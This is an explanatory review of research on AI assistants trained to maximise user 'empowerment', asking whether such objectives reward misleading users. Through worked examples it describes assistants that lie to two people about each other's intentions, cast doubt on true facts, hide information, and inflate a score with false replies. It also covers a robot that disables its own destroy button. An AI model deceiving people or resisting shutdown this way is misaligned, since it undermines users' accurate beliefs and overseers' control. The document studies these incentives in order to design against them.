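# Do AI assistants trained to empower their users mislead them? The experimental evidence

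## What it means to train an assistant on empowerment, and what would count as misleading

Most AI assistants learn from users' approval, or from a guess at what the user is trying to do. In a smaller body of research, they are trained on empowerment, meaning that the assistant's score rises when the user becomes able to bring about more outcomes, whatever the user wants. A robot trained this way might clear boxes out of a corridor without knowing where the person behind it is going. Experiments in games, control tasks and programming have shown that such assistants can be useful, but almost nobody has tested whether they mislead their users. No published experiment appears to have trained an assistant on empowerment and then checked whether its users' beliefs were true.

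There is a theoretical reason to check whether assistants trained to empower people mislead them. People act on what they believe, so an assistant that changes a person's beliefs also changes what that person does. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, expect that an assistant built to their design might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when true beliefs would leave everyone able to achieve less. Whether an experiment is evidence for or against that prediction depends on what its training rewarded and on the definition of "mislead".

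### Why leave the user's goal out

Researchers usually model assistance as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, and the machine has to infer it from the person's behaviour. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) point out that this can fail if the person doesn't act as the machine's model of people assumes, or if the true goal is missing from the machine's list of candidates. In their toy example, a robot operates four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses the person's goal wrongly picks B. A robot that tries to increase the person's options instead has reason to open both B and C, but no reason to open A, which is too small to walk through, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

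People also change their minds, and sometimes don't know what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to drop goal inference. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adds another reason, that training on human preferences can produce manipulation. Part of the appeal of empowerment is that it might avoid this known source of misleading behaviour, though training on it might also cause misleading behaviour in some other way.

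The argument for giving more options to a person whose goal is unknown is that very different goals tend to require the same intermediate steps. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, speculate that being able to reach many future states is among the most general of these steps, but concede that nothing guarantees this in the worst case. Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, their version of empowerment gives a lower bound on the reward a user obtains on average, provided that the user's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, show that when likely goals favour some states over others, a highly empowered position can be no help at all in adapting to them. Myers and colleagues also raise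 the objection that people sometimes want things that reduce their options. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and nobody wants an assistant that gets in their way. Both sets of proofs also assume that the state of the world is fully observable, so they don't address what happens when a user is wrong about it.

### Empowerment in bits

The measure comes from information theory. When one party sends a signal and another receives it, perhaps garbled, mutual information is how much the receiver learns, on average, about the signal sent. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Mutual information depends partly on which signals the sender chooses, and channel capacity is the highest value that any choice can achieve.

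Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), apply this to an agent in the world. The agent's actions are the signal sent, and what the agent's sensors register some steps later is the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

*E*(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is the present situation, *A* the agent's actions, *S*′ the later reading and I the mutual information. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, explain that in a world without chance the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach. A person whose next move can end in any of four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the door is locked so that every move ends in the same room, the person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

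The original definition of empowerment counts only effects that the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but Klyubin and colleagues do not treat this as control if the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly. Work on assistants has mostly replaced the agent's sensor readings with the later state of the world, which makes no difference as long as the user can see everything.

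Capacity describes what an agent could do, while effective empowerment is the information that the user's actions carry about later states, given how the user actually behaves. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker. A hiker on a summit with trails down every side has high capacity, but effective empowerment comes from actually taking different trails down. Myers and colleagues train on effective empowerment because a learning system only has samples of what the user does, not of what a more capable user might have done.

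Capacity and effective empowerment are easy to confuse. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) explain effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, only one of whom has a key. They say the agent with the key has more effective empowerment even if it doesn't choose to leave. By their own formula that seems wrong, because a key its owner will never use increases capacity but doesn't change effective empowerment.

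Capacity takes a lot of computation, so several experiments use an option-value proxy, a simpler measure such as the number or spread of states a user can reach. Franzmeyer and colleagues count reachable states, or measure how unpredictable the user's later state is, which requires only watching where the user goes. Du and colleagues use the variance of the end states in simulated runs. Such a proxy can count randomness as control, as a single move in the four-room example shows.

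| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Proxy: unpredictability of the end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four exits to four rooms; the user takes each equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Four exits to four rooms; the user always takes the same one | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| All exits locked | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Every exit leads to one of the four rooms at random | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

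Goal-attainment power, the measure Heitzig and Potham propose, starts from a long list of goals the user might have and adds up how reliably the user would reach each. A user who can attain any of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits, as before, but unreliable options count for less. With the setting they favour, four goals that the user would each reach half the time count for no more than a single certain one. The calculation needs a model of how people behave, including their beliefs about what others will do.

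None of these measures includes a term for whether the user's beliefs are true. Other researchers define empowerment differently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, calls an interaction disempowering to the extent that it makes the user's beliefs about reality inaccurate, or pulls the user's judgements and actions away from the user's own values. An assistant that deceives its user is then disempowering by definition, whereas under the measures used in the training experiments, one has to calculate whether the deception disempowered the user.

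### Two ways of training

Experimenters have used two different methods to build assistants from these measures. One is reinforcement learning, in which the assistant's actions are scored and training makes high-scoring ones more frequent. Myers and colleagues train their assistant this way alongside a simulated user, a program that stands in for a person. If the assistant happens on an action that raises the score in a way its designers never considered, training will make that action more frequent too.

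In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts an existing language model to make the continuations in a fixed set of example texts more probable. Ellis and colleagues train their programming assistants this way. Their procedure cuts a finished program at a random point and finds the longest stretch after the cut that a language model still rates as predictable. The assistant learns to supply that stretch and then stop, leaving the less predictable decisions to the programmer. Empowerment is used only to choose how much text the assistant learns from. No user, real or simulated, reacts to anything during training, so the assistant cannot learn by trial and error that false suggestions are rewarded. It can still pick up bad habits from the examples. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list imitation of manipulative text as a route to manipulation,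 separate from optimisation of human feedback.

### What a test might find

"Misleading" covers at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

By-product misinformation is false or misleading output that training did not reward for its effect on anyone's beliefs. Ellis and colleagues mention that an assistant will occasionally propose code that looks good but introduces a bug. They did not filter their training programs for correctness, so an assistant may have copied some of its errors from them. A programmer who accepts such a suggestion ends up with a false belief about the program that no training signal favoured. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes failures of reliability from strategic deception. An experimenter could detect by-product misinformation by counting misleading suggestions and measuring how often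 users took them for correct. To attribute it to empowerment training, the experimenter would also need the same figures for the same model without that training, since ordinary language models make plausible mistakes too.

Belief steering means changing what a user believes because the change raises the assistant's training score. An assistant might tell a cautious user that an unsafe exit is safe, since a user who uses all four exits scores higher than one who uses only three. Belief steering is broader than deception, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines as deliberately causing false beliefs. An assistant that helps a user by showing them where the key is has also steered a belief. Evidence of harmful steering would need a record of what the user believed, compared with the truth. It would also need some support for the claim that the assistant changed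 the belief because doing so raised its score. One approach is to retrain the assistant with a score that the user's belief doesn't affect, and see whether the false statements stop. If they continue at the same rate, they were probably by-products of training rather than belief steering.

An assistant can also withhold information or block the user's view of it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines an action as interfering with observation if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative view. The paper deliberately avoids the word "deception", because a person who knows how the assistant behaves can allow for what is missing, and will then be more uncertain but not systematically wrong. But someone who takes a thermometer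 reading at face value, without considering that the assistant may have interfered with it, can end up with a false belief. The assistant doesn't have to say anything untrue, since selective disclosure can change a person's decision even when every disclosed fact is accurate, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* points out. A test would therefore check whether the assistant chose a less informative action when a more informative one had the same effect and immediate reward. Such interference is possible only under partial observability, where the user sees only part of the true state.

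An assistant that withholds a fact because the user's ignorance raises the score is steering the user's beliefs by omission, so the categories overlap in this one case.

### Incentive and behaviour

A training objective can create an incentive to mislead people even if the trained assistant never does so. Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour would increase the reward a system receives during training, and they note that a system need not act on it. Training may be too short, the data too limited or the model too weak, or the system may learn another strategy that scores well enough. A system can also behave manipulatively without such an incentive, by imitation or, very improbably, by chance.

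Evidence of an incentive is therefore easier to get, because it doesn't require training a system. A researcher can compute the score when the user holds a true belief and again when the user holds a false one, with all else equal, and compare the two. Carroll and colleagues describe a way of drawing this as a diagram, with arrows from the system's action to its score. If one of the paths runs through the user's beliefs, the system has an incentive to influence them. Computing the scores then shows whether true or false beliefs score higher, and the answer may differ for capacity, effective empowerment and goal-attainment power.

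Behavioural evidence on whether these assistants mislead users requires a trained assistant, measurements of users' beliefs, and a comparison. Yang and colleagues make a suitable comparison, but for a different harm. They measure how much influence a bystander, someone the assistant is not trained to help, loses under the trained assistant relative to a reference assistant in the same environment. They do not measure beliefs, and a bystander who loses influence because they are stuck behind a box may still understand the situation perfectly well.

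A finding that an assistant did not mislead anyone is informative only if the assistant could have misled the user and stood to gain by it. Carroll and colleagues note that a system with little power to influence people will probably have no incentive to change them, and that designers can remove an incentive by restricting what the system can do. Both points apply to an assistant that can only push boxes around a room in plain view of everyone, so its good record doesn't show what it would do with a message channel, meaning a way to tell the user things.

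## How the training objectives respond to what a user believes

Some empowerment objectives are belief-blind, meaning that the score stays the same when only the user's beliefs change. Others are belief-sensitive, meaning that the score can change. A belief-blind objective gives the assistant no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. A belief-sensitive objective gives it a reason to influence the user's beliefs, though not necessarily towards the truth.

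### Where beliefs enter the formulas

Channel capacity, max I(*A*; *S*′ | *s*), does not depend on what the user believes. The maximum covers every way the user could choose actions, so how this particular user chooses has no effect on it. Heitzig and Potham point out that an assistant that maximised capacity would not model people's beliefs, and so would have no reason to commit itself to a plan that the user could rely on. The option-value proxy that Du and colleagues use does not depend on the user's beliefs either, because it simulates a user who moves at random.

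Effective empowerment replaces the best possible choices with the user's actual ones. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* it is a total over time, averaged over the ways the interaction might go:

average of Σ γᵗ I(*A*ₜ; *S*⁺ | *s*ₜ)

Here *A*ₜ is the user's action at time *t*, *S*⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later terms less weight. Any change in the user's behaviour can change the score, and a false belief often changes behaviour.

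Goal-attainment power also depends on behaviour, but it compares that behaviour with what the user might want:

log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ

The sum runs over possible goals *g*, and *C* is the probability that the user would reach *g* if they wanted it, discounted for delay. If a false belief sends the user the wrong way, *C* falls. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula's form from axioms. One axiom is that shifting some probability of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases a person's power, so ζ must be greater than 1. They favour ζ = 2.

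### Two doors

The following example does not come from any of the papers. A corridor ends in two unmarked doors, one leading to room A and the other to room B. A user is equally likely to want either room and will open one door. They believe whatever the assistant says about where the doors lead, and they act on that belief 90% of the time and otherwise open the other door. If the assistant says nothing, they guess. There is no discounting.

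| What the assistant does | Chance that the user gets the room they want | Capacity | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 90% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.70 bits |
| Says nothing | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 bit |
| Says the doors are the other way round | 10% | 1 bit | 1 bit | −5.64 bits |
| Shuts door B for good, so that the user ends up in A | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

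Effective empowerment is 1 bit whether the user is informed, ignorant or deceived, because in all three cases they open each door half the time and each door always leads to its own room. The deceived user opens door B when they want A and door A when they want B, but this doesn't change the result because mutual information measures how well the action predicts the room, regardless of which room the user wanted.

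An assistant trained on effective empowerment would therefore score the same whether it lied to this user or told them the truth, even though lying would cut the user's chance of success from 90% to 10%. The training score neither rewards nor discourages lying, so the assistant's honesty would depend on whatever else had shaped it.

Some beliefs change effective empowerment. Suppose the assistant warns the user that door B is dangerous, and the user then opens door A 90% of the time regardless of what they want. Effective empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, whether the warning is true or false. If the danger were real, the assistant would lose 0.53 bits by mentioning it, unless the injury would have reduced the user's later empowerment by at least as much. Effective empowerment therefore depends on how varied a belief makes the user's behaviour, and only indirectly on whether the belief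 is true.

The lower bound on reward that Myers and colleagues prove covers only the informed user, so the deceived user's 1 bit does not contradict it. Their proof assumes that the more an action is really worth to the user, the more likely the user is to choose it. A parameter β, which must be greater than zero, sets how strongly worth affects choice. If the right room is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, β is about 2.2 for the informed user, 0 for the guessing user and about −2.2 for the deceived user.

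Goal-attainment power does differ among the three users. The informed user would reach whichever room they wanted with probability 0.9, so their power is log₂(0.9² + 0.9²) = log₂ 1.62, or about 0.70 bits. For the guessing user it is log₂(0.5² + 0.5²) = −1, and for the deceived user log₂(0.1² + 0.1²), about −5.64. Setting ζ = 2 widens the gaps, but they would still exist with ζ = 1, when the figures would be 0.85, 0 and −2.32.

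Power can be negative here, although mutual information cannot, because the list of goals contains only the two rooms. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires every state, including the corridor, to satisfy at least one goal, which keeps power at zero or above. They set that axiom aside when they compare their measure with capacity, and the table also leaves it out. If being in the corridor also counts as a goal, the four figures become 1.39, 0.58, 0.03 and 1 bit, in the same order as before.

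The guessing user, who doesn't know which door is which, scores −1 bit, the same as someone who has no control over where the doors lead because they open onto a random room. Heitzig and Potham choose ζ = 2 partly because it makes full control and pure chance score symmetrically around zero. A person who fully controls which of *k* outcomes occurs has log₂ *k* bits, and a person for whom chance decides has −log₂ *k*.

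In the last row of the table, shutting door B leaves the user with 0 bits, which is more than they have when they must guess. An assistant that cannot tell the user where the doors lead would therefore score higher by taking the choice away. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a robot can do task A or task B and a person has two buttons. If the robot secretly decides what each button will do, the person's power is −1 bit with ζ = 2. If the robot just does one of the tasks, the person's power is 0 bits. If the robot says what each button does and commits to it, the person's power rises to as much as 1 bit, depending on how reliably they press the right button.

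In both examples, an assistant that can send messages scores highest by giving the user accurate information. Heitzig and Potham expect their design to produce false beliefs in situations with several people, where one person's expectations affect what another can achieve.

### Belief-sensitivity depends on the assistant's model of the user

Goal-attainment power responds to a user's beliefs only to the extent that the assistant's model of the user does. The assistant calculates −5.64 bits for the deceived user only if it correctly predicts what the user will do after hearing the lie. If its model of people ignored messages, it might predict a 90% success rate in every case, and would then calculate 0.70 bits however badly it had misled the user.

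In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, the assistant predicts the user's behaviour from how likely the user thinks they are to reach a goal, but the user's power depends on how likely they really are to reach it. The deceived user in the corridor expects to succeed 90% of the time but succeeds 10% of the time, so the 10% determines their power.

Those equations assume that everyone can see the whole world, so nobody could be wrong about the doors. A supplement extends them to partial observability, which brings the two quantities closer together. The user's real chance of success becomes an average over the states that the user considers likely, given what they have observed. Taken literally, this gives the deceived user a success rate of 90%, because they are opening the right door in the world they believe in. The measure would then penalise doubt but not confident error, since the deceived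 user's power would be 0.70 bits, the same as if they had heard the truth, while the guessing user's would stay at −1.

This may not be what Heitzig and Potham intend. They present the extension as one of several possibilities, and they assume that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Updating this way would protect anyone who knew how often the assistant lied. But if a user simply believes what the assistant says, a measure that accounts for beliefs could reward the assistant for convincing the user of something false.

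### When the assistant knows what the user wants

So far the user has been equally likely to want either room. Suppose instead that they always want A. Goal-attainment power doesn't change, because it adds up over all the goals the user might have, whatever they want at the moment. Effective empowerment does change:

| What the assistant does | Chance that the user reaches A | Effective empowerment |
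|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| Says nothing | 50% | 1 bit |
| Says the doors are the other way round | 10% | 0.47 bits |

When each action has its own outcome, the mutual information between actions and outcomes equals the entropy of the action, which measures how unpredictable the action is. A well-informed person who wants one thing is predictable. The informed user's entropy is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The deceived user is just as predictable and has the same entropy, while the guessing user's entropy is 1 bit.

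The objective therefore rewards doubt, and the assistant scores highest by saying nothing. This silence is belief steering by omission, and it lowers the user's chance of success from 90% to 50%. Lying about the doors would score no higher than telling the truth. But if the user already knew where the doors led, silence would not make them unsure. To score the full bit, the assistant would have to cast doubt on something true, for instance by suggesting that someone had switched the rooms.

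This result holds only if the goal is fixed or visible in the state, because effective empowerment is calculated given the state *s*. If the state reveals the goal, the informed user's choices carry 0.47 bits. If the goal varies and the state doesn't reveal it, they carry 1 bit and the advantage of doubt disappears. Myers and colleagues say their distribution of possible goals could describe either one person's aims or a population of people with different aims. An assistant that meets a new stranger each time faces varying goals, so the advantage disappears unless the strangers' behavior reveals their goals.

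The user's goal tends to become clear over a longer relationship. For their proof, Myers and colleagues define the state to include the full history of states and user actions. Suppose the user comes back every day for the same room, someone rearranges the doors overnight, and the assistant always says truthfully where they lead. On the first day, the user's choice carries 1 bit. After the user has gone to room A once, their next choice carries 0.68 bits, and after a second visit to A, 0.50. If the user has to guess each day, their choice always carries 1 bit. The assistant could therefore gain more from confusing a well-informed user as it gets to know them better.

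Because effective empowerment is a total over time, what happens after the choice can reverse this. Suppose that room B is a dead end and room A has three further exits, which the user takes equally often. If each term counts only the next state, reaching room A adds log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Telling the truth then scores 0.47 + 0.9 × 1.58 ≈ 1.90 bits, more than the 1 + 0.5 × 1.58 ≈ 1.79 bits for silence. With two further exits instead of three, silence scores higher, at 1.50 bits to 1.37. Whether an assistant gains from a user's doubt therefore depends on the environment as well as the objective.

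### When the state is a transcript

The results for the two doors are derived from the published formulas and from assumptions about the user. They show what would raise the score, but it is conjecture that a trained assistant would discover it. With language models, it is also unclear what should count as the state of the world.

Ellis and colleagues define the state as the text of the program so far. Their version of effective empowerment considers only the user's next token (a word or piece of a word) and measures how much knowing it reduces uncertainty about the text to come. They note that this can't exceed the token's entropy, and they use a language model's estimate of that entropy as a stand-in for empowerment. If the text to come includes the token itself, the user's empowerment equals the token's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the token is.

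Suppose both doors in the corridor lead to room A, and the user chooses by typing "left" or "right". Their choice has no effect on where they end up, so it carries 0 bits if the outcome is measured by room, but 1 bit if it is measured by a transcript that records what they typed. A user who typed at random because the assistant had confused them would therefore score very well on the transcript measure. The assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained had no user to learn this from, but one trained by reinforcement learning on the same quantity, with users who react to it, could learn to confuse them to raise its score.

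Leaving the user's own words out of the score would not solve the problem, because the assistant's replies are also part of the transcript. If both doors lead to room A, the assistant could still answer "You are now in room A" to one choice and "You are now in room B" to the other. The user's choice would then carry 1 bit of information about the reply, and a user who was told "room B" and couldn't see which room they were in would have a false belief. The assistant could get the same bit honestly by repeating back which door the user had picked, but the score doesn't penalise the false reply.

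The original definition of empowerment has the same weakness, because it measures outcomes by what the agent's sensors register. An assistant that controlled those sensors could make a useless action seem to have an effect. Myers and colleagues give a related warning that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might raise its score without helping anyone.

Some evidence suggests that replies can inflate a score of this kind, though it comes from language models acting alone, not from people using assistants. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) define effective empowerment over the underlying state of the world but have to estimate it from text. They tested three sizes of one model on a customer-service benchmark in which the model calls software tools. On the retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3–7% of the time,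 the smaller models had higher empowerment scores. These models had made up many different invalid tool calls and received many different error messages, which the estimator counted as outcomes under their control.

The same estimator also detected real control. In another test, a model had to find a username and password on a hidden page and use them to log in to a shop's administration site. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.09, which is negative because of the approximation. A text-based score can therefore reflect both what an agent achieves and how varied the replies are, and it may be most misleading when the agent achieves very little.

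In the customer-service test, the software that wrote the error messages was not rewarded for them. An assistant trained to raise its user's score would write the replies itself, and it might learn to give noticeably different answers to different requests even when the truthful answer was the same for all of them. Song and colleagues designed their estimator to treat different wordings of the same fact as one outcome, so rephrasing would raise the score little, and stating a different fact would raise it more. If so, a better estimator could strengthen the incentive to make things up. This is conjecture, and it assumes that the assistant has no equally rewarding way to vary its answers honestly.

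## What formal models predict about deception by an empowering assistant

People with false beliefs usually achieve less, so an assistant trained to empower them usually has a reason to tell them the truth. Formal models support this when the assistant helps one competent person. But when it helps several people with competing interests, or knows something it cannot say directly, in some modeled cases it does best by misleading people or hiding things from them.

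### Why telling the truth usually pays

A person who is deciding what to do can always ignore a piece of information, so having it can't make their best option worse. Decision theorists therefore say that the value of information is never negative. Emmons and colleagues give an example in which this leads an assistant to expose its own failures. The assistant is installing CUDA, software that lets programs use a graphics card, on a remote machine that keeps no logs. The installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. A user who can't tell whether it worked does best to skip the experiment, and gets 0. If the assistant switches on logging before the installation, the user runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and gets 0.5 on average.

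That assistant shares the user's reward instead of maximising empowerment, but goal-attainment power can create a similar incentive, as it did with the two doors. Channel capacity creates no such incentive. Suppose a person's keystrokes pass through an unbreakable cipher and the result decides the fate of the world. Every sequence of keys leads to a different future, so the person's capacity is enormous, but they have no idea what to type to get the future they want. The argument that empowerment favours honesty therefore works only for measures that depend on whether people can get what they want.

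Even then, the truth can lower the score if it leads someone to give up their options. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases the person's power by adding something they could do, but taking it removes almost everything else they could do. Suppose the person could otherwise attain the equivalent of 100 goals for certain, and the robot discounts the future by 1% per step. The robot then hands over the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million.

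Heitzig and Potham (2026) find a similar result about off switches. Their robot would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroys the robot, because people would then lose its help for good.

Neither robot needs to lie, because each controls the pill or the button directly. An assistant that controlled only what people knew would face the same trade-off, and might score higher by denying that the pill existed or saying that the button was broken. This extrapolates from the models, and a truthful warning might work just as well on someone who hadn't made up their mind.

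### Promises the assistant cannot break

Heitzig and Potham's main result about honesty is about binding commitments, which limit what the robot can do later. In the two-button example, binding itself to labels on the buttons is the robot's best choice only if the person presses the correct one more than about 71% of the time. If the person makes mistakes more often than that, the robot would score higher by doing one of the tasks without asking.

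Leaving the buttons unlabelled scores badly because, in the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham assume that people judge each button by the worst thing the robot might do after they press it. Without a promise, both buttons look equally bad, so the person presses one at random.

Heitzig and Potham say they adopted the worst-case assumption to give the robot an incentive to make commitments. They do not defend it as realistic. In this example, the robot would have that incentive even without the assumption, because people who averaged over what the robot might do would also find the unlabelled buttons equally good.

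In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham turn the example into a general proposition. They assume a single, perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out. They also assume that the robot always takes the highest-scoring action and can bind itself at the start to any plan without randomness, and that the person's possible goals don't depend on whether the robot binds itself. Under these conditions, the robot can do no better than to commit to the plan it would have followed anyway.

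Suppose one robot silently follows a plan, while another commits to the same plan and the person knows what it will do. The person with the second robot can still behave exactly as they would have with the first, so their chance of reaching any goal, and therefore the robot's score, is at least as high as with the silent robot. If knowing the plan would change what the person does, the score is usually strictly higher.

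A binding commitment can't be false, so the proposition doesn't compare true promises with false ones. But the same reasoning applies to false promises. A person who expects the wrong plan makes the best choice for that plan, which can't be better than the best choice for the real plan. In practice, a robot couldn't explain every detail of a complicated plan. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot with only a few buttons would label them with plans that together serve as many goals as possible. Those labels would omit a lot, but they wouldn't have to mislead anyone.

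### When false beliefs stop people getting in each other's way

The proposition covers only one person. Emmons and colleagues point out that in games where players have competing interests, common knowledge can leave every player worse off. An assistant that empowers several people might then gain by keeping some of them misinformed.

In a worked example in the supplement to the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham imagine two rational people who each have one goal and can either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If both defect, the probability is 1/6. If only one defects, the defector is certain to succeed and the other person succeeds with probability 1/3. Each person therefore does best by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do, and the robot can choose what each of them expects.

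Heitzig and Potham do not set the score's parameters in this example, so the last column below uses the values they favour elsewhere and the 2026 formula for combining people's power. If the two people succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula gives −log₂(1/*p*₁² + 1/*p*₂²), which puts most weight on whoever has less power. The final row is not in their example.

| What they expect | What they do | Chance of success | Are they right? | Combined power |
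|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expects defection, the other expects cooperation | One cooperates, the other defects | 33% and 100% | Yes | −3.32 bits |
| Both expect defection | Both cooperate | 75% each | No | −1.83 bits |
| Both expect cooperation | Both defect | 17% each | No | −6.17 bits |
| Each expects a 40% chance of cooperation | Each cooperates 40% of the time | 50% each | Yes | −3.00 bits |

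The robot scores highest by making each person believe the other will defect. Each then cooperates, expecting to succeed a third of the time, but succeeds three-quarters of the time.

The lie can leave a person worse off than honesty would. Someone who would have defected against a cooperator goes from being certain to succeed to having a 75% chance. The lie still scores higher partly because the robot's score penalizes inequality. If mutual cooperation gave each person only a 50% chance, the false beliefs would score −3 bits, still more than the −3.32 bits in the first row, even though the average number of people who succeed would fall from 1.33 to 1.

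An assistant that considered only the user would not need to lie here. It could truthfully convince the bystander that the user would defect. The bystander would then cooperate, and the user would succeed for certain.

### Expectations that come true

A false expectation that an assistant creates can become true because people act on it. Suppose two drivers meet on a road with no rule about which side to use. If each picks a side at random, they pass safely half the time. If an assistant tells each driver that the other will keep right, and they believe it, both keep right, even if one of them had been about to keep left.

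Game theorists call a pattern of behavior an equilibrium if expecting it from others leads everyone to follow it. Keeping right is an equilibrium for drivers. Mutual cooperation is not one in Heitzig and Potham's game, because anyone who correctly expected the other person to cooperate would defect. An assistant that wants both people to cooperate, and can change only their beliefs, has to keep at least one of them mistaken about what the other will do.

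The deception is hard to repeat because, after one round, both people may notice that the other cooperated. If they expect the same again, both defect, and their combined power falls to −6.17 bits, far below what accurate expectations would have given them. To keep deceiving them, the assistant would have to prevent them from learning what happened or give each a new reason to distrust the other. The incentive to deceive is greatest when people meet only once or seldom find out what others did.

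It also depends on people not knowing how the assistant works. If they knew that it always predicted defection, they would learn nothing from the prediction and would have to form their expectations in some other way. Heitzig and Potham's example avoids this problem by letting the robot set people's beliefs directly.

An assistant could achieve much of the same benefit honestly. It could toss a coin in front of both people to decide who cooperates. Before the toss, each would have a 67% chance of success, for a combined power of −2.17 bits, although their power would become unequal again once the coin landed. If the assistant could enforce an agreement to cooperate, both people would succeed 75% of the time with accurate beliefs, so lying would have no advantage.

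### Whether this is a fault, and how to penalise it

The evidence for this behaviour is a small constructed game in which each person has only one possible goal, although the power measure is meant to cover many. Heitzig and Potham expect a similar effect when people have various goals, but they argue this only informally. Their 2026 paper omits the worked game and lists the manipulation of mutual expectations among behaviours that they hypothesise "without formal analysis".

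They also doubt that this deception is clearly undesirable, since the robot would deceive people only when doing so increased their combined power. Their case is better if people would have agreed to be deceived. The constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), treats it as deception to try to give people false beliefs that they haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood the situation. Before they knew who would have to give way, both people in the game might prefer a 75% chance to the 67% from a coin toss. But anyone who fully understood the situation would know that the other person was about to cooperate, so they would defect. They could approve of the lie as a policy, but it would work on them only if they didn't realise the assistant was using it.

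Both of Heitzig and Potham's papers suggest reducing the incentive to deceive by penalising the gap between what people believe others will do and what the robot's model predicts they will do. They call this gap the Shannon divergence. One standard version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two match and 1 bit when a person is certain of something that never happens. In the game, the lie leaves both people completely wrong, so the penalty would be 2 bits multiplied by the weight the designers chose. Accurate expectations would score higher than the lie once that weight exceeded about 0.75. Heitzig and Potham note that the penalty would also encourage the robot to share its model of human behaviour, since people's ignorance increases the gap too.

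The proposed penalty covers only beliefs about other people, so an assistant could still mislead someone about where a door leads or whether a button works. The assistant also calculates the gap from its own models of what people believe and how they will act, so it could miss a false belief. And it could sometimes close the gap without informing anyone, by making people behave as others already expected.

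An assistant needs to reason about people's beliefs both to manipulate people and to help them coordinate. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* makes the general point that reasoning about other minds can support both cooperation and deception.

### Hiding things for the user's benefit

An assistant may also hide things from a single user whose goals it shares. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some partially observable assistance games, every optimal pair of strategies requires the assistant to interfere with what the user observes, even though the assistant has an equally effective and more informative action available.

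In their simplest example, a user asks an assistant to list which of ten versions of the CUDA software package are available to install. Only some of the available versions work with the user's other software, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can hide any versions but can't send a message. The user then picks a version from the list, and both get a reward of 1 if it works. The assistant's best strategy is to hide the incompatible versions.

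This is consistent with the theorem that information never hurts, because the user can learn something from the shortened list that they couldn't learn from the full one. If they know that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, they can infer that the remaining versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole strategies, taking into account what a user could infer from knowing the assistant's strategy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies without interference in this second sense.

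The user in the example can install a working version without understanding any of this. A user who takes the list at face value will also install one but may wrongly conclude that the missing versions are unavailable, and the reward is the same whether or not the user draws that conclusion.

Emmons and colleagues study assistants that share the user's reward, so their result doesn't automatically apply to empowerment. Suppose six versions are available, two of them work, and the user picks at random from the versions they see. Suppose also that all failed installations leave the computer in the same state, and that goal-attainment power counts only the goal of having a working version.

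| | Full list | Only the compatible versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a working installation | 33% | 100% |
| Capacity | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Effective empowerment | 1.25 bits | 1 bit |
| Goal-attainment power (ζ = 2) | −3.17 bits | 0 bits |

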